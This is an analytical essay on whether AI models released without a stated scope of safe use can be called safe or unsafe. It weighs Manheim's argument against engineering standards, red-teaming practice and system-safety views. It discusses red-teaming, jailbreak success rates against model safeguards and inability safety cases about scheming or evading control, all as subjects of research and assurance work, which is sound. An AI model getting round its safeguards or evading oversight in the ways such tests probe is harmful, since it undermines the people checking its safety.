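# Whether an AI Model Released Without a Defined Scope of Safe Use Is Unsafe

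## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI model is a trained network that turns inputs, such as a written question, into outputs, such as an answer. Developers release a model either by running it on their own computers and offering access as a service, or by publishing its trained parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download. The best-known models are general-purpose. One model can write software, summarise a contract, tutor a child or discuss a medical symptom, and its developer did not build it for any one of these jobs. Makers of other products that can injure people usually say what the product is for and test it against a published safety standard, a set of requirements that the product can fail. People in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing serious harm, disagree about whether a model released without a stated purpose and this kind of testing is unsafe,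 and they often disagree first about what "safe" means.

### Manheim's post

*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), a short post by David Manheim, gives a blunt answer to this report's question. It appeared on May 2, 2023, on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long debated AI risk. On the funding site Manifund, Manheim writes that he founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), where he leads the research and policy work, and that he is a visiting lecturer at the Technion, a technical university in Israel. The Technion's page *Dr. David Manheim* lists biological and technological risks as his specialities. He has since worked on the kind of document he complained was missing in 2023. In a mid-year update, ALTER (2026) reported that he attended the April meeting of the international committee on AI standards in Singapore, and that ALTER contributed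 to draft documents on the risks of generative AI and the limits of reliability testing.

The post came seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and commenters used that model as their test case. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things before its release. One commenter recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the company's safest model yet. Manheim was objecting to claims of that sort. He wrote that he wanted to clear up a confusion among people outside the AI safety community, and he said in the comments that he included the people who build the models. In his view, they call a model safe without saying what would count as unsafe. He wrote that they often mean "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone."

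Manheim concludes that a public release must come with a clear indication of what people can safely use the system for, verification that it passed a relevant standard, and a clear instruction not to use it elsewhere. He writes that a model released without these "is an unsafe model", and that anyone who claims otherwise "seems fundamentally confused about what safety means for such systems". He added that until a safety standard for machine learning models exists, they are not "partly safe", "assumed safe" or "good enough for consumer use". In the post, he does not specify who should do the verifying or what makes a standard relevant, though he prefers one that people agree is sufficient for a specific application.

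In the comments, Manheim conceded that passing a standard does not guarantee safety, and he agreed with a critic that some things are safe or unsafe regardless of what anyone knows about them. He suggested a longer title for the post, which said roughly that if nobody can reasonably say that a system is unsafe in some specific way, then nobody can claim that it is safe in that way. This thesis is weaker than the original because it limits what people are entitled to say about the model rather than describing the model itself.

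### Models and systems

Manheim's sentence refers first to a model, then to what "the system" can safely be used for, and finally calls the model unsafe. Many engineers would distinguish between the two terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines a model in its glossary as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an application that people can use. Safety engineers tend to define a system more broadly, including the people and procedures around the software.

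A bank that puts a chat assistant on its website may use the same model that a games company uses for its characters. The bank's system also includes the instructions the bank wrote for the model, a filter that blocks certain topics, a limit on which accounts the assistant can access, and the staff who take over when a customer complains. A fault in any of these can hurt a customer without any change to the model.

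How a developer releases a model affects how much of the system the developer controls. A company that offers its model as a service can add filters, watch for abuse and cut users off. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so other people build the rest of the system, and Bengio and colleagues note that they can use and modify the model without restriction. Some writers conclude that "safe" is the wrong word for a model. One of them, Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that people who talk of "AI safety" mistake a component for a system, according to the centre's *AI Safety Category Error* (2026).

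### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is the bad outcome itself, and safety standards differ on which outcomes count. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the definitions from two standards. ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, limits harm to physical injury or damage to people. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, uses the term "loss", which also covers damage to property and the environment and the injury or death of animals.

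A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm will occur with the severity of that harm. A loose stair carpet, for example, is a hazard, and a broken hip from tripping on it is a harm. The risk depends on who uses the stairs and how often, so it is close to zero in an empty house. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies both definitions to the most capable AI models.

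For an AI model, the hazard might be an ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The size of the risk then depends on who can reach the model, what safeguards are in place, and what else an attacker would need. There is no settled list of harms. Feakins and colleagues point to influential work that considers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that flatters its users and feeds their delusions could cause psychological harm that falls far below that threshold.

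ISO 26262 also limits hazards to cases where the harm would come from malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as a failure or as behaviour that departs from the design intent. This restriction fits AI models badly. A general-purpose model that gives an accurate answer to a dangerous question has not obviously malfunctioned, and its developer may never have decided how it should respond. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from gaps in the specification and from the technical limits of a system that works as designed.

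Precautions seldom eliminate risk. Engineers call what remains residual risk, and acceptable risk is the residual risk that someone has judged tolerable for a given use. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant, which cannot run without some chance of a radioactive spill. British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the person responsible for a risk to stop reducing it once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

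### Verification and validation

Manheim asks for verification, which engineers distinguish from validation, though usage varies by field. Both start from a specification, which defines how the system should behave. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines verification as providing reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). It defines validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?").

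A smoke alarm can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification calls for 85 decibels at three metres. A technician measures 86 decibels at that distance, so the alarm passes verification. A family then hangs it in the bedroom of a deaf grandfather. It meets the specification but will not wake him, so it fails validation for this use. The same alarm would work in the bedroom of someone who can hear it.

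Manheim bases his argument on the fact that a product cannot be verified without a requirement it could fail to meet. Validating it requires a known use. Both the requirement and the use are hard to specify for a general-purpose model, whose possible applications he described as varied and uncertain.

### How safety standards define "safe"

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers in practice list the hazards, analyse the risk of each and add precautions until no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk, then deem the vehicle safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to work out the vehicle's total risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look at Redefining Safety*, considers this a low bar, since it means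 only that the car is not dangerous enough for a recall. He compares it to requiring only that food be non-toxic, when most people expect more from a meal.

UL 4600 defines "safe" differently. The standard applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, according to the scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the third edition also covers driverless trucks. Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe if the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable, as its safety case defines that term. "Acceptable" means sufficient to achieve the overall level of risk that the safety case sets. Koopman and Widen observe that this gives the people who write the safety case a good deal of latitude, because they must define "safe" and then show that the vehicle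 meets their definition.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that engineers should start a safety case when development begins and update it until the system goes out of service. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, but Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI have so far relied too heavily on tests of the finished model.

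An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a driverless taxi, it might be the mapped streets of one city, day or night, except in heavy rain. A human pilot can be trusted to stay out of a storm, but a driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left its domain and respond safely. Koopman and Widen count this as part of what safety requires.

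Both definitions of "safe" involve a judgement. ISO 26262 bases it on the moral concepts of a society, while UL 4600 leaves it in the first place to whoever writes the safety case. Both also make safety depend on the context of use. ISO 26262 includes the words "in a certain context", and a UL 4600 safety case covers a given application in a given environment. These standards are for road vehicles and do not settle what "safe" should mean for a language model, but they show that Manheim's demands are ordinary in engineering. A developer that stated a model's safe uses and told people to keep to them would be supplying something close to an operational design domain.

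Stated conditions can still leave out part of the danger. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. Some of these vehicles had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. Stopping lowers the chance of a crash but can also delay a fire engine. Partly for this reason, Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, including legal and ethical ones, that the people affected have a say in. They would also remove the reference to a given environment from the definition of a safety case, because an autonomous system will eventually meet conditions its designers did not foresee. They prefer the term "acceptable safety" to "safe" alone.

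### Three answers

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model that has passed no standard, without saying what it is for or where it should not be used. Manheim holds that the model is unsafe. A rival view is that only a particular use of a model can be safe or unsafe, not the model itself. Others hold that safety comes in degrees, so one model can be safer than another, or safe in some respects, before any standard exists.

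## The case that such a release is unsafe

Manheim's post leaves some of its steps unstated. In its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

1. To call a product safe is to say that it will not fail in certain ways.
2. Someone must therefore say what counts as failure before the word "safe" tells anyone anything about the product.
3. Verification presupposes requirements that the product could fail to meet.
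4. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, checks for kinds of failure that people already know about, and there is no agreed bar for the results.
5. Red-teaming therefore cannot give a model a pass.
6. A developer that releases a model with no stated uses and only a red-team report has not shown that the model is safe for any use.
7. A model that nobody has shown to be safe for any use is unsafe.

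*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* never states the last step of its argument, though its conclusion depends on it. Manheim defended the opening steps in the comments with a made-up word. He wrote that if someone calls a thing "qwrgz", he cannot agree or disagree and can only ask what they mean. Listeners are in much the same position when a developer calls a model safe without saying what would be unsafe.

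### What red-teaming can establish

The factual part of this case depends mostly on claims about red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research literature and examined six publicly reported exercises, including Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a large public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They found no consensus on what red-teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results. Some organisers looked for a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, while others asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so risks that took more work to probe may have gone untested. The organisers of only half the exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour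 they found.

Feffer and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to disclose, and their cases are now several years old. More recently, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) still reported many open questions about how to run red-teaming exercises in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws on Microsoft's experience. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that red teams start from different threat models (assumptions about who might cause harm and how). Two competent teams can therefore test the same model for different things and both report that they red-teamed it.

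Even a better-organised exercise could not rule out undiscovered weaknesses. Herley (2016) makes this point about computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure, because a year without break-ins may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. Likewise, a red team that breaks a model has shown that it has a weakness, but one that fails may have missed it.

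Herley's point applies to claims with no time limit. Nobody can confirm by observation that a lock will never be picked, but a test can show whether it resists a given set of tools for ten minutes. A red team could set similar conditions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers decide in advance what level of risk they would accept for the weakness they are looking for, which would give the team a starting point for a pass mark.

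### The metal rod

Manheim's example of a product with a testable claim is a metal rod, which may carry a rating for a maximum load, a length of time and a range of temperatures. He gives no figures, so suppose the maker rates a rod to hold 500 kilograms for 1,000 hours at any temperature from 0 to 40 °C, bending by no more than two millimetres. A laboratory can test this by hanging 500 kilograms from sample rods at 0 °C and at 40 °C and measuring the bend after 1,000 hours. The rod fails if the samples bend by more than two millimetres.

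The rating does not make the rod safe for every job. Manheim writes that a rod passes or fails for a given application, according to the requirements of the larger system it belongs to. A theatre can use this rod to hang a 300-kilogram lighting rig in a heated hall for a two-week run (336 hours), because the load, duration and temperature all fall within the rating. The owner of a cold store kept at −20 °C cannot rely on it. The rod might hold there, but nobody has tested it at that temperature.

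Standards for real metal parts have the same kind of limits. ISO's *Mechanical properties of fasteners made of carbon steel and alloy steel* (2013) covers bolts, screws and studs, and ISO confirmed in 2025 that it remains current. The tests take place between 10 and 35 °C, and ISO warns that the parts might not keep the specified properties outside that range. The standard sets no requirements for corrosion resistance, fatigue or weldability, so a builder who buys a conforming bolt for a sea wall can see that it does not cover rust.

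Manheim also uses the rod to answer the objection that a developer cannot know in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model. He pointed out in the comments that the maker of a rod does not know how people will use it either. The maker can measure properties that matter for many jobs, and whoever builds something with the rod can compare those measurements with what the job requires.

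One commenter replied that a rod is so simple that a few numbers describe almost all of its behaviour. Manheim answered that cars are complicated and still have clear safety standards. But the commenter had already objected that people know in detail what a car is for. A general-purpose model is as open-ended as the rod and at least as complicated as the car, while neither example has both difficulties. The examples show what it means to meet safety requirements, but not whether anyone can write such requirements for a model.

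### A chatbot with a red-team report

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot and announces that it is safe for everyday use. The only other thing it publishes about safety is a red-team report. Forty testers made 9,000 attempts to get harmful answers and succeeded 210 times, after which the company trained the model to refuse most of those requests.

Manheim's first condition is a clear indication of what people can safely use the system for. "Everyday use" includes both drafting a wedding toast, where a confident mistake is a nuisance, and asking whether it is dangerous to mix two medicines, where a confident mistake could put someone in hospital. Until the company says which uses it intends, testers cannot know which wrong answers matter, and customers cannot know what the announcement covers. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*,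 compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Experienced red-teamers also start from the use. The first lesson Bullwinkel and colleagues list is to understand what the system can do and where people apply it.

The next condition is verification that the model passed a relevant standard. The company's testers got harmful answers in 2.3 percent of their attempts, but nobody had set a pass mark, so this result cannot show whether the model passed. It also does not estimate how often ordinary users will get harmful answers, because the testers chose questions meant to elicit them.

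Other industries do have pass marks. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. At the lowest level it may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the time, and at the highest between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. Engineers choose the level by how much they need to reduce the risk.

Unless people agree on a standard for the application, the company sets its own. It could look at its 2.3 percent result, decide that anything under 5 percent is acceptable, and declare that the model passed. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies already set their own thresholds. They criticise safety frameworks in which companies promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or attaching a number to the promise.

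Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also held that in a democracy the engineer's role ends with measuring the risk, and society decides how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West are writing about military systems and critical infrastructure, so their demand for numerical limits applies less obviously to a chatbot that helps with homework, though it applies quite directly to one that answers questions about medicines.

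Even if everyone accepted the standard, customers would have to take a company's word that it had passed unless someone outside the company could check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". They note that public information about tests rarely gives the exact conditions or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Developers that admit outside testers can still influence the timing, the scope and what the testers publish. Outside checks can also find faults. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers identified safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

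The remaining condition is a clear instruction not to use the model outside its defined scope. Suppose the chatbot does earn a verified pass for short conversations with adults about cooking and travel. A start-up then uses the same model to build a companion app for lonely teenagers and tells parents that the model has passed its safety test. The statement is true, but the test did not cover teenagers or conversations that go on for months.

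A model's safety can depend a good deal on how long it is used, which is a reason to include duration in a defined scope of safe use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge only across separate conversations. A user may give faint signs of harmful intent in one conversation and then make a request in another that looks innocent on its own. Tests that use only single short conversations would miss this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that work on their own for long periods, where the company's existing tests failed to catch unwanted behaviour.

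Some uses of a model emerge only after it has been tested. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) cite AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. They write that no internal audit of the model had foreseen or tested for this use. A list of forbidden uses would probably have missed it too, but it would have been covered by an instruction to keep to listed uses, which is the kind Manheim asks for. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar limit on audit findings, which can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer apply.

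### What Manheim does not claim

One critic wrote that standards had not saved other branches of engineering from drifting into failure. Manheim replied that this shows standards are insufficient, not that they are unnecessary. Herley's work on security supports him. Anyone can check whether a system meets a list of defined security goals, but an attacker can still succeed with a method nobody thought to list. In their 2024 paper, Manheim and colleagues went further and argued that fixed audit standards can do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date.

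He also does not claim that red-teaming is worthless. In the comments he called evaluations and red-teaming "a great idea", and added that his point was that people would not run them unless they thought a model might perform badly. This is hard to reconcile with the post, where he wrote that without a standard the "exploration or verification" of a model's safety is "meaningless". The critic quoted that sentence to him and asked how else to interpret it.

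The argument needs only the claim that a red-team report falls short of a pass, not the stronger word "meaningless". Such a report can still help a developer find and fix faults. Feffer and colleagues similarly consider red-teaming valuable but write that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also describes red-teaming as a small part of the set of tools developers should use.

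### What "unsafe" means in the conclusion

Manheim's conclusion has at least three possible readings, and his premises do not support them equally well.

On the most radical reading, the word "safe" has no meaning when a developer applies it to such a model. This reading assumes that a claim of safety refers to certain failures and that someone must say what they are, so the claim is empty if nobody has. But "unsafe" is then just as empty, and nobody can call the model unsafe either. The post's title suggests this too, since it refers to systems that *cannot* be unsafe. The reading also fits few real releases. The imagined company's report names some failures, even if it leaves out others, and Manheim accepted in the comments that a vague description of failure allows a vague idea of safety.

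A more modest reading is that nobody has grounds to say that the model is safe. The company may mean something definite by "safe for everyday use", and it may even be right, but its report does not show that it is. This reading follows from the argument's points about verification and red-teaming, and it does not depend on "safe" being meaningless. It is the best supported of the three readings and is close to the weaker thesis that Manheim put forward in the comments. The company can still make a weaker claim about safety if evidence short of a verified pass counts as grounds, but otherwise it can say nothing in favour of its model's safety.

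The conclusion can also be a rule that people should treat the model as unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Engineers often follow such a rule. The owner of the cold store leaves the rod on the shelf, because a rod with the right rating costs little and a falling load could kill someone. To support the rule, the argument needs another premise about how bad it would be to trust an unsafe product and how much people would lose by refusing a safe one. For the chatbot, both depend on the job. A hospital has good reason to keep an unverified model away from questions about doses, while someone who refuses its help with a wedding toast gains very little safety.

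Manheim calls the model itself unsafe, and none of the three readings is enough to establish that. The argument reaches that conclusion only through its last step, that a model nobody has shown to be safe is unsafe. Commenters offered counterexamples to that step, which is also hard to test for a reason Herley gives. To refute the claim that every system without a certain precaution is insecure, a critic would have to find a secure system without that precaution, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley considers this a weakness in such claims because no evidence could correct them.

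Manheim could make the last step true by defining "unsafe" as "not verified as safe". People can define terms as they like, but Herley points out that nothing about outcomes follows from such a definition. A security team that defines six-character passwords as insecure has not shown that people with longer passwords fare any better. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

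## The case that only a particular use can be safe or unsafe

Manheim calls the model itself unsafe. Many safety engineers would object to that description before looking at any evidence, because they think safety is a property of a particular use, not of a model. A hospital's dosing assistant can be safe or unsafe, and so can a school's homework helper that runs on the same model. In their view, asking whether the model itself is safe is a category mistake, like asking whether the word "seven" is true when only sentences can be true or false. If these engineers are right, companies that call their models safe are making the same mistake as critics who call them unsafe.

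### Khlaaf's operating envelope

Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) set out the engineering argument eight weeks before Manheim's post. It starts from the premise that engineers cannot list a system's hazards, or estimate the risk of each, without knowing what the system does and for whom. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that engineers could never finish listing its hazards. Khlaaf calls evaluating its risk "intractable" unless someone defines an operating envelope, the conditions in which its designers expect it to behave properly. Without one, nobody can work out how dangerous the model is, though this does not mean that it is dangerous.

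Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and goals. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement, which describes what the system should do. For a self-driving car, a system requirement might be to get into the correct lane before a turn. Under the matching safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could always get into the correct lane and still break the safety requirement by cutting in front of lorries. Engineers can write the safety requirement only because they know that the product is a car and that it shares the road.

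Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain from self-driving cars to define the missing scope of safe use. The original covers conditions such as road layout and weather, which have little relevance to a chatbot, so Khlaaf proposes five broader categories. The last column below gives Khlaaf's example for a program that classifies images of skin as cancerous or not.

| Category | What assessors record | Skin-cancer classifier |
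|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, from a starting list of 17 that includes law, journalism and human health | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone with a role, including people whose data went into training and people who check the outputs | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface | Training data |
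| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, age, disability or language that could expose some people to more harm | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect, such as data, computing power or money | Data |

Under "users and agents", Khlaaf splits the "human in the loop" into nine roles. Companies often treat having a person in the process as a safety measure without saying what that person does, for example whether they correct the system's outputs or answer for its mistakes.

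The hazard in the skin-cancer entry is that the training images do not properly represent some groups. The trigger is someone using the classifier on non-white skin, and the feared effect is that it labels a cancer as benign. Khlaaf scores this 2B, where 2 means "critical", the second-worst of four severity levels, and B means "probable", the second-highest of five frequency levels. The team would then add a precaution, such as collecting more images of darker skin, score the hazard again and repeat until no undesirable risk remained.

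The likelihood rating, B, is the weakest part of the score. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihood outside the paper and says it will require new methods, because a learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The assessment is also a lot of work, since Khlaaf asks assessors to go through every category and consider how the entries interact. If only the main entries are counted, the last four categories combine in 6,384 ways (8 × 6 × 19 × 7) for a single field of use. Most of those combinations will be trivial, but a field such as "human health" covers many products, and Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use.

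### Dobbe and the curse of flexibility

Khlaaf thinks that engineers can assess a general-purpose model one use at a time. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, is more pessimistic. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts of the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, which manages hazards by studying machinery, people and organisations together. Leveson treats safety as a property of that whole system at work in its environment.

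Dobbe's main complaint is that AI researchers measure reliability and call it safety. A single component can be reliable, so it makes sense to test a model for reliability. But a perfectly reliable facial recognition system can help someone with bad intentions single out a minority. A safe system can also contain an unreliable component. Weather models in aviation sometimes get the forecast wrong, but flights stay safe because real-time measurements correct the predictions and pilots train for sudden changes.

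Tests of a model alone can therefore make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use. A general-purpose model could still be part of a safe system, as the aviation example suggests. To argue that it could not, Dobbe needs what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits how complicated a bridge design can get, but software developers face no such physical limit. They can always add another function, and when something goes wrong, commercial pressure favours a patch over a redesign. They are limited instead by how much people can understand, and Leveson thought the worst cases were those in which nobody has a clear idea of what the software should do or what it must avoid.

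Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. Its developers cannot explain its inner workings, and they hope that other companies will build many different products on it. The people who train the model are therefore far removed from the clinic or power station where a product is used, and the people who work there have little control over how the product works.

Engineers normally derive a part's safety requirements from the whole system it belongs to. A part that belongs to no particular system has no such requirements to meet, and Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. Dobbe answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, because their generality leads to their use in more complex settings with hazards of their own.

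That answer fits awkwardly with the rest of the argument. If "safe" applies only to whole systems in context, then so does "unsafe", and a general-purpose model is neither until someone puts it to use. A model's complexity is a good reason to expect trouble, but that is a separate argument. This problem doesn't undermine Dobbe's practical advice, which is that many safety-critical jobs call for a simpler model that engineers can analyse.

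### The phishing email

Another argument for this view concerns deliberate misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious file or link. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a short, friendly email to an employee in a company's accounts department. The email should be about a real project, mention an urgent deadline and ask the employee to open the attached schedule. The model writes it, and the criminal attaches a file that installs malware. A project manager could have made the same request, received the same text and attached a real schedule. The criminal's email is an attack because of its attachment, which the model never receives.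 A model that reliably refused the criminal would therefore have to refuse the manager as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point of attack. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. The argument also applies to disinformation. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

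Models have access to more of their surroundings than they did in 2024. *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) points out that they browse the internet and answer emails. If one model wrote and sent a phishing email and built the fake web page, it would have most of the evidence it needed to refuse. But the attacker can ask for the email alone and do the rest elsewhere. The same article concludes that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using models for harmful tasks.

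Another remedy is to get the context from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checks on the user, such as proof of affiliation with an institution, before a service releases certain kinds of content. This could work for detailed questions about viruses, which relatively few people need to ask, but hardly for office email. The checks would also be part of the service around the model, so they support the view that safety depends on more than the model.

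Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. They set aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying models makes sense. Even within misuse, they allow exceptions for content that is a problem whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

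Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader objected that the model cannot detect whether the person has consented. A developer can still choose to block all nude images, and many do, because this restricts users far less than blocking all emails. For releases in general, they want assessors to look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow.

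### When the model itself seems safe or unsafe

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This is a claim about where to intervene, and a developer can add precautions to a model without deciding whether "safe" describes models or their uses. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse requests is not useless, so the two essays disagree less than their titles suggest.

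The deeper claim, that a model has no safety of its own, is harder to defend when a model is too weak to do a given harm in any setting. A small model that only suggests the next word on a phone keyboard cannot design a pathogen, no matter who uses it or why, so we can rule out that harm without knowing the use. Some safety cases for large models rely on a similar "inability" argument that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting.

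Such arguments have to say what "the model" includes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) says a safety case from Google DeepMind should make clear whether the "AI model" it covers is the language model alone or also includes long-term memory, tools and guardrails. A model that cannot do something by itself may be able to do it with a search engine and a program that runs code. An inability claim therefore has to cover the model together with whatever people could realistically attach to it.

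It also covers only the harms it names. The keyboard model that is no use to a terrorist would be dangerous if a clinic let it complete prescriptions. Still, its protection against terrorist use comes from the model itself. Jeffrey Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes the reverse situation, where the protection comes from a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however clever the model inside it is. Snover's example shows that a system can make a powerful model harmless for one job, but not that protection always has to come from the system.

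Output that is harmful in any context makes a better case for calling a model unsafe. No product makes it acceptable for a model to produce sexual images of children on request, so the hazard lies in the model, even if access and filters still affect the risk. Memorised copyrighted text is a weaker example, because reproducing a chapter for the novelist who wrote it harms nobody.

The category-mistake argument works better against calling a model "safe" than against calling it "unsafe". One intolerable kind of output can be enough to make a model unsafe. An overall verdict of "safe" would have to cover every harm in every realistic setting, so it isn't enough to show that the model is incapable of one of them.

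### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two kinds of work behind this dispute. Upstream safety examines what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen an application, such as whether it could help make a weapon or evade human control. Downstream safety is traditional engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it.

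They illustrate the importance of context with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply and take particular care over its control software. In a factory, maintenance staff are probably most at risk, so the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance. Engineers could not tell which of these precautions the robot needed by assessing it alone.

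Engineers sometimes assess a part before they know where it will be used. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, calls this a "safety element out of context", which looks like a useful precedent for model developers. McDermid and colleagues find such assessments difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to each front wheel and another to the rear axle, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. The same fault can matter more in one layout than another, because a motor that cuts out on a single wheel may pull the car to one side. Analysing every layout is more complicated than analysing one actual car, even with only a few layouts, and nobody could list every way a general-purpose model might be used.

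The two traditions also work with very different failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. In reported upstream tests, attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues write that this seems a very long way from acceptable, but that it depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

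McDermid and colleagues still see value in upstream work. Models tend to do worse when conditions differ from their training data, and a downstream engineer can turn that general weakness into questions about a particular car, such as whether one trained on French roads would misread a German sign, or detect it too late because the sign is a different size. They sketch a safety case in which the evidence about the general-purpose model forms one module and the argument about the whole system forms another.

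Some dangers would be hard to find without information from model developers. A company might use a second model to check the first, but two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations and could miss the same mistake. The company needs to know how both were trained, which it cannot learn by studying its own customers. Dobbe is right that tests of a model alone cannot establish that a product is safe, but the company may be unable to establish the product's safety without those tests.

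### Policing, medicine and aviation

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, ask whether organisations can assure general-purpose models in settings where mistakes do serious damage, using policing as their example. They agree with Khlaaf that a general-purpose model has no defined operational scope, and they describe how this limits the use of evidence from one task to assess another. A police force can learn from another force's study of face-matching software because the task is the same, but a study of how well a language model summarises witness statements is little help in predicting how well it would rank incoming reports by urgency. Police therefore have to gather new evidence for each deployment while they are already relying on it.

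Unlike the system-safety writers, Relins and Birks analyse the model itself. They argue that its learned biases and its plausible but unreliable explanations carry over into every product that uses it. A police force that buys a tool with a single button marked "summarise" has still bought a general-purpose system. A difference in outputs explains the apparent conflict with Snover's hot-dog example. Anyone can check a choice between two labels, but a summary can mislead through what it leaves out even if every sentence in it is true.

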